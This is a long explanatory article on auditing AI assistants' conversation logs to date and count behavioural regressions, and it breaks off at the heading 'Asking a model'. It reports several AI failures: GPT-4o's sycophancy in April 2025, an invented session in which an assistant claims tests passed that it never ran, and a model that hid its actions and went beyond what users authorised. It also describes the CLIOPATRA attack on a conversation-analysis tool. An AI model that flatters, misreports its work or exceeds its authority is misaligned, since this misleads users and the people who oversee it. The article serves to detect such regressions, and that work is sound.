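# Dating and counting an unwanted behaviour in an AI assistant's conversation logs

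## What it means for a deployed assistant to get worse, and what logs record

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude Code, answers questions and carries out tasks using a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. The companies that run these assistants keep changing them after release by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions and altering the software through which people use it. They intend most of these changes as improvements, but some make the assistant worse. It may begin to flatter people, for example, or to report work it never did. A *behavioural regression* is an unwanted change in an assistant's behaviour compared with an earlier period.

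The first sign of a problem is often a run of complaints that the assistant has picked up a bad habit or just feels worse. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes teams that have no tests ready at this point as "flying blind", because they can only guess at a fix and see whether the complaints stop. Complaints are a poor guide to how common a habit is or when it started, but the developer usually has better evidence in its stored conversations. In a log audit, the developer searches these conversations for the habit, counts the cases and sees when they became frequent.

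### The model and the harness

When people say that ChatGPT or Claude has got worse, they are talking about a system with at least two parts. The *model* is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The *harness* is the software around it: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), the default settings, any memory of earlier conversations, the tools, and the rules for how much of a long conversation the model receives. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent, meaning an assistant that acts through tools, involves evaluating the harness and the model working together.

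Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows how much the harness contributes in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness adds the user's request to the end of a long list that already holds tool definitions, instructions written for the particular model, and notes on which folders the agent may change and which directory it is working in. Given this list, the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The harness runs the requested tool, adds the output to the list and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Once the conversation passes a certain length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. The user wrote only the request, and a change to any of the rest can alter the assistant's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code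 quality reports* describes such a case from the spring of 2026, in which three changes outside the model made Claude Code worse but did not affect the model's API.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request, and smaller versions that take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models. Two people using the same product at the same time may therefore get answers from different models, and the mix can change from week to week without any announcement.

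### What a log holds

A *transcript* is the stored record of one conversation. It contains the user's messages, the assistant's replies and, where the developer keeps them, the tool calls and the model's reasoning. A *session* is one continuous conversation, made up of one or more *turns*. A turn is one user message and everything the assistant does before the next user message. Bolin uses the word this way and notes that a single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's tracing feature likewise records each turn as one unit, from receiving a prompt to producing a response, with smaller units inside it for each request to the model and each use of a tool. Writers on agents sometimes call each step of tool use a turn, which changes the denominator of a rate "per turn".

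An invented session with a coding assistant illustrates what the logs contain. The "effort" setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers.

| Turn | Start | Software version | Effort | User's request | Tool calls and results | Closing reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | 3.4.1 | high | Fix a date error in an invoice script | Edits the file; runs the tests, and 14 of 14 pass | Error fixed, all tests pass |
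| 2 | 10:19 | 3.4.2 | medium | Add a second currency | Edits the file | Currency added, all tests pass |
| 3 | 10:24 | 3.4.2 | medium | Show the test output | Runs the tests, and 2 of 14 fail | Two tests fail |

The tool calls show that the test run the assistant reported in turn 2 never took place. A log that kept only the messages would contain two nearly identical reports of success, one true and one false, and no way to tell which was which.

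Real logs are less tidy than the table. Anthropic's *Session Management* shows transcripts as files with one line per message or event. Each line has a type and a timestamp, and identifiers link a reply to the message before it. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description of the same kind of file, adds the session's identifier, the working directory and the software version to every line. It also shows that a line of type "user" can hold either something the user typed or the result of a tool call. The invented session would fill 14 lines in such a file (three requests, four tool calls, four results and three replies), and seven of them would be labelled "user". An analyst who counted each of those seven as a turn would find a false report in one turn out of seven instead of the correct one in three. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, on a related product,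 describes an identifier that avoids this error. Every event set off by a single user prompt shares it, so an analyst can rebuild the turn exactly.

Version fields need similar care. The software version can change in the middle of a session, as it does between turns 1 and 2 above, and Pearce notes in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* that Claude Code records it with each message partly for this reason. An analyst who assigned whole sessions to the version they began with would wrongly attribute the false report to version 3.4.1. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, part of an open standard for logging, has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that generated the response. The two can differ, for instance when the software asks for "the latest". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* adds a class of error for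 failed operations, which helps analysts distinguish server faults from unwanted behaviour. Field names in Claude Code's files also reflect the division between model and harness. In *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line*, Pearce observes that fields with underscores in their names generally come from the model's interface, while the harness adds those with capital letters inside the name.

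A transcript also records only the conversation. Anthropic distinguishes it from the *outcome*, the state of the world at the end. Some regressions are visible only in the outcome. For example, an assistant may write that it has booked a flight, but the reservation matters only if it is in the airline's database.

### When, how often and why

Auditors investigating an unwanted behaviour need to find out when it began, how often it occurs and what caused it. These questions require different evidence, and auditors often have good answers to two of them but none to the third.

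The *onset* of a pattern is the time at which its underlying rate rose. This may differ from the day someone first saw the pattern or complained about it, because rare cases may have existed all along, and complaints may lag by weeks or arrive in a burst after one popular post. The pattern's *prevalence* is the share of turns that show it, or the share of some other unit if the analyst names it. The choice of unit can change the figure considerably. If a pattern occurred independently in 2% of turns, about 18% of ten-turn sessions would contain it at least once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users. An analyst can't convert that share of users into a share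 of turns without knowing how many turns those people had and how many of those turns showed the signs.

For both of these questions, the auditor needs a definition of the pattern, a timestamp on each turn and a total to divide by. The log supplies the last two. To establish cause, the auditor needs to know what the assistant would have done without the change, which no log records. In the invented session, the false report comes just after a new software version and a lower effort setting. Either could have caused it, and so could the request, which was also different. It could also be chance, if the old version made such reports now and then. More transcripts would rule out chance, but they would not separate the effects of two changes that always occur together. Some possible causes are never logged. A record may name the model that answered, but it doesn't include the rewards that shaped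 that model in training.

A developer can know for months that a habit is growing without knowing why. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company first counted its models' frequent use of the word "goblin" in November 2025 but did not explain it until the following spring. The dates still help with the search for a cause, because a change that reached users after the onset cannot have started the pattern. An auditor who dates the onset too early will therefore rule out the change that was responsible.

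### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's behaviour worse. The update was to GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained right away that the assistant had become absurdly flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. This behaviour is usually called *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

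Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which was the quickest repair available. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. A count of sycophantic replies by calendar day would have mixed the old and new models on the Thursday and again during the rollback, when the system prompt had also changed. OpenAI later wrote that it had also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service, so users did not return to exactly the system they had before.

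Results for the update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in its A/B test. For the A/B test, OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage with those of everyone else. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who spoke to more than 40 current and former employees, add that people in this test were more likely to come back daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. The only warning came from some expert testers who had talked to the model and said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had no measurement of the problem to weigh against the good results, and it launched the update.

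The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test judged the result partly by the same kind of rating. If users rate flattery highly in the moment, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on both the training reward and the test.

OpenAI published two accounts within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave no rollout dates and did not explain why testing had missed the problem, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, published on May 2, and likened it to a good postmortem of a service outage. Most of the details above come from it. The second account is longer but less certain about the cause. It offered an "early assessment" that several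 changes, including the new reward and adjustments to memory and to the freshness of the data, had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that teams examined the ingredients of HH and traced the problem to the weight given to exchanges that users liked. They also differ from the company on what it knew beforehand. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it.

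The date the sycophancy began is less certain than the date of the rollout. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so he meant more than the April one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the sycophantic versions included GG, which OpenAI released in late March and later restored in the rollback. Also in March, company leaders received an influx of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. This evidence is only suggestive, because the emails were not a representative sample and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a count of sycophantic replies by date. But if the rate had already risen in March, April 25 was when the sycophancy became impossible to overlook, and the rollback removed only the latest part of it. The conversations that could have settled the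 question passed through OpenAI's systems, but its investigators were searching them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would let behaviour problems block a launch, even on qualitative evidence, and that it would add sycophancy to its deployment tests. By August it was measuring sycophancy on live traffic. In a random sample of assistant responses from early A/B tests of GPT‑5, OpenAI found that the prevalence of sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the most recent GPT‑4o. It published only these relative falls, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy was with either model. On a fixed set of test prompts, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052, which is consistent with the fall on live traffic.

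OpenAI later made the opposite decision to the one of April 2025. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a model due for release that October. The model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. It had improved on laziness, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off in which a model that persists when a task gets difficult is also more likely to go beyond what the user authorised.

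## Obtaining transcripts and knowing which conversations are missing

No auditor can obtain every conversation. If the same kinds of conversation are missing throughout the period, the calculated rate may be wrong, but its rises and falls will usually reflect real changes in the assistant's behaviour. It is worse if the kinds that are missing change partway through, because the effect on the rate can look just like a change in the assistant.

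### Who can see what

A model's developer has the most material. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over seven months. Anthropic could also check its labels against telemetry, the usage data that the software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions its classifier marked as creating or modifying code did show code changes. A developer normally also knows which version served each request and when each change went out. But the study excluded non-interactive use, in which no person exchanges messages with the assistant, so it would have missed any behaviour that occurs only there. Anthropic calls such use a substantial share of activity.

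A company that builds a product on someone else's model can log everything that passes between its software and the model, and its own release dates. It can't see what the provider changes behind an unchanged model name, or whether other customers have the same problem. Its logs may also be the only ones left. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' Claude Code transcripts for 30 days, and organisations on its Enterprise plan can arrange for it to keep none. Claude Code also sends Anthropic no usage metrics or error reports by default if a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

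A user of a coding assistant may have full session files on their own computer. Claude Code's files contain everything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output, and can also contain the system prompt and tool definitions. But they cover the work of only one person or one small group. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 to estimate how much faster the tool made them. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times across the group. When colleagues differ this much, the group's average could shift because one heavy user is on holiday, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

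People with no logs of their own can use public collections. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts, from open-source developers. Its collection program keeps finding new public projects and adding their sessions, which is useful for most research but can change the mix of developers from month to month.

### Gaps that can pass for an onset

Retention rules are a common cause of trouble, because they remove some people's conversations sooner than others'. Anthropic applies these periods to Claude Code transcripts on its servers:

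| Transcript | Kept for |
|---|---|
| Consumer account, user allows use for model improvement | 5 years |
| Consumer account, user does not allow it | 30 days |
| Commercial customer, standard terms | 30 days |
| Commercial customer, zero data retention | Not kept |
| Any session the user sends with the /feedback command | 5 years |
| Any session the user shares after a satisfaction survey | Up to 6 months |

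Suppose an analyst searches every consumer transcript still in storage. The last 30 days include all consumers, while earlier months include only those who opted in. If the behaviour appears in 1% of opted-in users' turns and 3% of other users' turns, and each group produces half the turns, the measured rate doubles from 1% to 2% at the 30-day mark, even though neither group's rate changed. The analyst can detect this error by repeating the search ten days later. If deletion caused the increase, its apparent date will have moved forward by ten days, whereas the date of a real onset would stay the same.

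Complaints can distort the record in the opposite direction. For commercial customers on standard terms, the only transcripts older than 30 days are those that somebody chose to send in, often because something had gone wrong. The older months will then look much worse than the latest one, and this apparent improvement could easily hide a real onset in the latest month.

Analysts can avoid the 30-day step by leaving out everyone who opted out. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues did this when they sampled about 1.1 million conversations for OpenAI in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), so their results describe only people who let OpenAI train on their messages. Leaving out those who opted out doesn't remove the problem completely, since a new consent screen might lead many users to change their setting at once.

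By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts on a user's own machine after 30 days. A user who notices a bad habit in March and searches the files may find the first example in early February because no older files exist. Recent versions keep transcripts of any age for sessions that the user started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, a related product. Transcripts older than 30 days may therefore come only from those two products. If the habit is rarer there than in the terminal, it will seem to have begun a month ago. The first step is to postpone the deletion. Willison, who calls the default "nasty", set the limit to 99,999 days, or about 274 years.

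Users delete conversations too, and developers remove accounts. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, and users who gave their age as under 18. The last exclusion would hide a habit that mainly affected minors. Deletions are harder to deal with because they accumulate. If people tend to delete conversations that went badly, older months will have lost more of them than recent ones, and the habit will appear to grow over time. Temporary chats, which some assistants offer, may never reach the log at all, and Claude Code has a similar setting that stops it writing transcripts. If people start using these options after a privacy scare, sensitive conversations will drop out of the record from that date, along with any habit that mostly appeared in them.

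A log may start to include a group of users partway through the period it covers. People have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, but Chatterji and colleagues had logged-out users' messages only from March 2025, so they excluded them all for consistency. If they had included them, the sample's mix of users would have changed in the same month that OpenAI released GG, one of the sycophantic versions of GPT‑4o. An auditor looking for the start of the sycophancy could have confused the two changes.

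Excluding a product from the data matters most when users move to or from it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated set of statistics on ChatGPT, leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex. Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help fell from 12% of consumer ChatGPT use in July 2024 to around 5% a year later, possibly because programmers had moved to coding agents and to direct use of the models. If an unwanted behaviour affected 10% of technical answers and no others, its prevalence in consumer ChatGPT would have fallen from 1.2% to about 0.5% over that year, while any programmers who had moved would still have encountered it elsewhere.

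A conversation in the log may still be incomplete. If the log does not keep attachments, a grader cannot tell whether the assistant misquoted a contract. An analyst may then drop every conversation that had a file, which would hide any fault in how the assistant reads documents. Messages may also be cut short. Chatterji and colleagues, for example, cut each message to 5,000 characters before classifying it. That did little harm in a study of what users wanted, but it could hide behaviours that appear at the very end of a reply, such as a false report that all tests passed. If replies grew longer, more of those endings would be cut and the counted rate would drop.

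The model's reasoning is also missing from some transcripts, because providers often withhold it or supply only a summary. Suppose an auditor counts apologies by searching whole files, and a software update starts saving reasoning that often contains apologies. The count will jump on the day of the update, even though the replies users read haven't changed. The auditor can prevent this by searching only the parts of the transcript that were logged throughout the period.

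Logs also contain messages that don't belong in the count. A tool result can carry the label "user", as in the invented session in the previous section, and a message that looks typed may have been written by a language model or inserted by a tool. *RealSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, took the first user request from sessions in *SWE-chat*, kept 718 and removed 871. A language model had written 542 of those removed, and a tool had inserted 273. METR had the same concern about its staff's files, but a spot check of 100 supposedly typed messages from its most advanced user found no obvious mistakes. The proportion of such messages evidently varies a lot between collections, and it can also change over time within one. If a team has 1,000 typed turns a week and 20 show the habit, its rate is 2%. If an automated job then adds 1,000 machine-written turns without the habit, the rate falls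 to 1%. If the habit also doubled among the typed turns that week, the rate would stay at 2% and the increase would be hidden. *absolutelyright*, a free program for Claude Code users, separates typed prompts from tool results, expanded commands and the traffic of subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts.

Duplicates can inflate a count in the same way. If the software copies earlier messages into a new file whenever a user resumes a session, one bad reply will appear several times. Networks of automated accounts are another source of duplicates. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes many accounts that used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play. A network like that could make the behaviour appear to start when the network did and stop on the day Anthropic banned it.

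### Counting without reading the conversations

Having the transcripts doesn't mean that anyone may read them. Nobody on Chatterji's team saw a single message. At Anthropic, a small number of employees can read conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing its usage policy. For research, Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, in which Claude reads the conversations and analysts see only totals and descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describe the process:

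1. The analyst specifies the products and dates to study, and the tool draws a random sample of conversations.
2. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user at any point. Ordinary code handles simple facts like the number of messages.
3. If a question has fixed answers, the tool tallies them. If it is open-ended, the tool converts each answer into a list of numbers so that similar answers lie close together, and then sorts them into groups, or clusters. Claude names each cluster after reading 50 answers from inside it and the 50 nearest answers outside it.
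4. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes clusters that reveal private information.
5. The analyst receives the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. They tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right category. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged that Claude had summarised 96% of them accurately. Anthropic warns that these tests only measured how well the tool identifies topics. Nobody validated Claude's answers to questions about how a model behaved, and an audit of an unwanted behaviour consists almost entirely of such questions.

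Tallies are much safer than clusters for dating when a behaviour began. The tool produces different clusters each time it runs, even on the same data, so a cluster called "unwarranted praise" may appear in April but not in March only because the cluster boundaries fell differently. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence and clusters to learn what each category contains.

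Minimum group sizes can also create a false onset. Suppose the tool samples 5,000 conversations a day and hides any group smaller than 50, and the behaviour rises steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% of conversations over 50 days. The daily chart stays blank for 25 days, until the rate reaches 1% (50 conversations a day), and the behaviour then seems to start suddenly. With a yes/no question, the auditor can recover the hidden count by subtraction, because 4,970 "no" answers out of 5,000 leave 30 "yes" answers. Anthropic knows this is possible and does not treat it as a breach of privacy in itself. Subtraction doesn't work for open-ended clusters, and Tamkin and colleagues say the tool is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

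In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool. A Stanford laboratory used Claude.ai conversations to study how people divide work with Claude, and an Oxford laboratory used them to study how people feel while using it. METR used Claude Code conversations to study how much time coding agents save. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations in April and May. All the conversations came from consumer plans, and METR's sample included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic could review the write-ups for privacy, confidential information, material that might help people break its rules, and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings.

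METR's study is the closest to a regression audit. Anthropic chose a period spanning a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after it. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. An auditor could use the same design to check whether a behaviour became more common after a release, but would need to compare carefully because the people who switch to a new model first may use it for different work.

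The pilot also showed that questions can produce misleading results when nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's own researchers normally refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review for each revision. They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data. In Oxford's study, Anthropic removed all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the descriptions misleading. Its staff could see only the output, so they might well have missed an equally bad question if its results were believable.

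Anthropic also altered or removed some clusters, mostly ones that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. The loss is small for most purposes but serious for an auditor studying an unwanted behaviour that appears mainly when users are trying to defeat the safeguards.

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London, which had two weeks to try to identify any user. The laboratory identified none, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. Larger minimums will protect users better, but they will also hide more of the rare habits and make the false-onset problem worse.

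*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that this audit missed a serious kind of attack. An attacker who knows a few facts about someone plants conversations that resemble that person's. The planted text makes the tool group these with the real conversation and reveal the real one's contents in the group's description. The researchers tried this on their own copy of the tool, using artificial medical conversations. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the conversations, with almost no wrong answers. Anthropic had judged such an attack extremely difficult in practice, because it publishes the dates of a study only afterwards and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their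 acquaintances may know the design in advance. In their experiments, however, the target's conversation was always in the sample, so the 65% is not the chance of success against a real user. The experiments do show that the tool's internal checks can fail, and much of the protection then depends on whether the relevant conversations are sampled.

A formal guarantee of privacy is possible, but it makes the counts less precise. For its Signals statistics, OpenAI adds random noise to every count, which puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single message. The noise is the same size for large and small counts within a release, so it matters most for rare categories. These statistics cover what users ask for, not how ChatGPT behaves. If OpenAI published counts of behaviours in the same way, a behaviour found in 0.1% of messages would appear about 100 times in its monthly sample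 of 100,000, or about three times a day, before noise was added.

Finding when a behaviour began raises a further privacy problem because it requires following the behaviour over many weeks. Anthropic assessed the privacy risks on the assumption that each study has its own sample and time window, and says it would revisit the assessment if it supported research over longer periods.

### A sampling plan

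An auditor with access to individual transcripts can avoid many of these traps by choosing the sample carefully. The auditor first writes down which products, plans, accounts and dates count, then lists all the turns that qualify. For each day and model version, the auditor draws the same number of these turns at random, for example 500.

Equal samples matter most around a release. If a new version handles 5% of traffic on its first day, a simple random sample of 1,000 turns will include only about 50 from it. With 500 turns from each version, the auditor can compare the two properly. To estimate the rate that users experienced, the auditor must weight each version by its share of traffic. If the behaviour appears in 1% of the old version's turns and 5% of the new version's, the unweighted average is 3%, but the rate across all traffic is 1.2%. OpenAI similarly weights each day in Signals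 to match its true share of the month's messages, because its logging system has changed over time.

The auditor should sample turns directly from the full list of turns. Chatterji and colleagues sampled conversations first and then one message from each, so a message in a long conversation was less likely to be selected. Suppose 90 conversations have one turn each and 10 have ten turns each, and the habit appears in 1% of turns in the short conversations and 5% in the long ones. The true rate is 3.1% of turns, but sampling one turn per conversation would give 1.4%. Tamkin and colleagues used two other methods. One sampled conversations, so long and short ones counted equally. The other sampled the model's outputs and kept each conversation only once, so long conversations were more likely to appear. If an auditor changed method halfway through the period, the habit could appear to start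 then only because of the change.

It is best to sample each day's conversations after the same delay, say a week, so that users have had equally long to delete them and automatic deletion has not yet removed any. If privacy rules prevent the auditor from keeping the transcripts, a grader can label them before they expire and the auditor can keep the labels.

The auditor should also choose the sample before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to start the date range just before a memorable bad reply, or to keep adding days until a rise in the behaviour appears. Saving the list of selected turns and the random seed that produced it lets someone else check that this did not happen.

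Transcripts from complaints belong in a separate file. They are useful for defining the pattern and checking that the counter can detect it, but including them in the count would distort the rate. Adding 200 complaint transcripts, 90% of which show the habit, to 10,000 random ones with a rate of 1% would raise the result to about 2.7%. If most of the complaints came in after one popular post, the habit would also appear to begin on the day of the post.

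The auditor should record how many turns each exclusion removed on each day. A jump in any of these numbers near the apparent onset is a reason to doubt that onset. The auditor can then recount the behaviour using only accounts that were active and eligible throughout the period. If the rise disappears, it probably came from a change in which accounts were in the log.

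## Turning a complaint into a pattern that can be counted

Once auditors have a sample of turns, they need a rule for deciding which turns show the habit. Complaints rarely include one. For example, "it keeps asking whether to continue instead of finishing" leaves unclear whether an assistant is at fault for asking before it deletes a database, or for finishing a job and then offering to do something extra. Two people who answer these questions differently could read the same 500 turns without misreading any of them and still report very different rates.

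People also use similar words for different behaviours. *ChatGPT's Communication Patterns Have Become Problematic*, a post on OpenAI's forum, objects that every reply ends with a question about the user's preferences. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) criticises the offers of further information at the end of answers and welcomes their disappearance. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for developers who use that model, says that on long tasks the model sometimes asks permission for a step the original request already covered, so the user has to reply "continue" or "go ahead". Someone could describe any of these behaviours by saying that the assistant "keeps asking". If an auditor counted all three together, the total could rise because the assistant made more offers, even while it was getting better at finishing its work.

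### Writing the rule

The example complaint is about unfinished work, so the definition should be too. An auditor might write it like this:

| Part of the definition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unit | One turn, judged by the user's request, the tool calls and the closing message |
| Include | The assistant ends the turn by asking permission for, or merely announcing, work that the user had already requested and that it could have done at once |
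| Exclude: a good reason to stop | The next step is irreversible, would really change the scope of the task, or depends on something only the user knows or can decide |
| Exclude: finished work | The assistant has done everything requested and offers something extra |
| Exclude: the user's choice | The user interrupted, or had asked the assistant to check in at this point |

The list of good reasons to stop comes from the developers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the model to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* gives almost the same list and adds cases where something concrete blocks the work.

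Some users want the assistant to ask more often. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco objects to a passage in Claude Code's system prompt that tells the assistant to proceed without asking because the user is not watching, a claim Milco calls false. Anthropic recommends nearly the same passage to developers but warns that it can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. An audit that treated every question as a fault would count that side effect as an improvement. Auditors can avoid this by counting justified questions under a separate label and checking that they don't disappear along with the unjustified ones.

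Some cases will still be hard to place, and the auditor should write down a decision for each as it comes up:

- The assistant writes "Next, I'll update the tests" and stops. This counts, because the user has to reply before anything happens, just as with a question.
- The assistant has a good question about one part of the task but leaves other parts undone that don't depend on the answer. This counts too. Anthropic's guide tells the model to do all the independent work first.
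- The assistant suggests moving to a new session because the conversation has become long. Anthropic has seen Fable 5 do this occasionally, mostly when the harness shows the model a countdown of its remaining space. It counts if requested work remains and there was still room to do it. The harness may well be the cause, but the label describes only the behaviour.
- The user remarks that a page loads slowly, and the assistant explains why and asks whether to fix it. This doesn't count, because the user never asked for a change.

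The choice between counting turns and counting tasks matters because every unnecessary stop adds a turn. If a user sets ten tasks and the assistant finishes nine in one turn each but stops three times during the tenth, the log will contain 13 turns. Three of these, or 23%, show the pattern, although it affected only 10% of the tasks. Both figures are correct, but either one alone could easily mislead a reader.

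Here is how the rule labels four invented endings to the same request, which was to rename a field in twelve files and then run the tests:

| What the assistant did | Closing reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed four files | "Four files are done. Shall I continue with the other eight?" | Counts | The request covered all twelve |
| Changed twelve files; all tests passed | "Everything passes. Want me to update the manual as well?" | Does not count | The work is finished and the manual is extra |
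| Changed twelve files; found that the tests erase a shared database | "The tests will erase the shared database. Should I run them?" | Does not count | The next step is irreversible |
| Changed four files | "Four files are done. Next, I'll change the other eight." | Counts | The assistant announced the work but didn't do it |

### Searching for phrases

A phrase search is the simplest way to count. Searching these four replies for "shall I", "should I" and "want me to" would flag the three questions, but only one of them shows the pattern. The search would also miss the announcement.

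A programmer known online as yoavf (2025), in *Claude said I'm absolutely right!*, offers a public example of this kind of counter. It's a website that tracks how often Claude Code tells its creator "You're absolutely right", which yoavf jokingly calls a measure of "how often Claude Code validates my life choices". *Claude "Absolutely Right" Counter Script*, the instructions for the program that collects the counts, lists two regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for some variation in the text:

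```
You(?:'re| are) absolutely right
You(?:'re| are) right
```

The part in brackets matches either "'re" or " are", so the longer expression matches both "You're absolutely right" and "You are absolutely right". The shorter one matches only "You're right" and "You are right", so the program can count plain agreement separately. Neither expression matches "You're completely right", "Good catch", or phrases written with a curly apostrophe.

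A search like this takes little effort to run over years of transcripts, and anyone can see why it counted a given message. The script uploads a total for each day rather than a share of turns, so a busy day can look like a bad one. The bigger difficulty is that the phrase can appear without the behaviour people dislike, which is agreeing with users whether or not they are right. If a user points out that an output file is empty, and it is, then "You're absolutely right" is true. The count also depends on how often users have something to correct. An assistant that uses the phrase after half of all corrections will use it twice as often if it starts making twice as many mistakes, even though it has not become more flattering.

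Developers can also remove a phrase without removing the behaviour. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in mid-March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", including "If you want…". siddh's *chatgpt* shares a GPT-5 system prompt that bans closings such as "would you like me to" and "shall I", though OpenAI has not confirmed that the prompt is its own. After a change like that, a search for the banned phrases would find far fewer of them, even if the assistant still stopped early and wrote "Ready when you are".

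The search should cover only the assistant's closing messages, because stored system prompts and reasoning can add matches that no user saw. The system prompt passage that Milco dislikes contains "Want me to…?" and "Shall I…?", so a search of whole files would find both phrases in every session from the day the developer added it, and the chart would show a sharp increase on the day of the attempted fix.

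### Counting actions

An auditor can avoid the problem of wording by counting what the assistant and the user did. For early stopping, the most useful evidence is often the user's next message. If it is only "continue" or "go ahead", the assistant probably stopped when it could have carried on. This test works for announcements as well as questions, but it would also flag the sensible question about the shared database if the user answered "go ahead". It also misses cases where users gave up or finished the job themselves.

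Other habits leave traces in the tool calls. A coding assistant that has stopped studying code before changing it will read fewer files for each edit it makes. *Agent scope evasion*, a summary of one team's log data, reports that this ratio fell from 6.6 to 2.0 around the model updates of March 2026. A fall that large deserves investigation, but the ratio can also fall for harmless reasons. An assistant that reads 20 files and makes five edits has a ratio of 4. If its developer adds a search tool that shows the relevant lines from ten of those files, the assistant may open only the other ten, and the ratio drops to 2 even though the assistant has seen everything it needed. Writing new files also lowers the ratio, since there is nothing to read first. The share of edits to existing files that the assistant made without first looking at the file is closer to the complaint, provided the count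 covers every tool that can display a file.

Once written, these counters are nearly as easy to run as phrase searches, but they need a log that keeps tool calls in order. They also don't show whether the user wanted the action, which an auditor can learn only from the request.

### Asking a model

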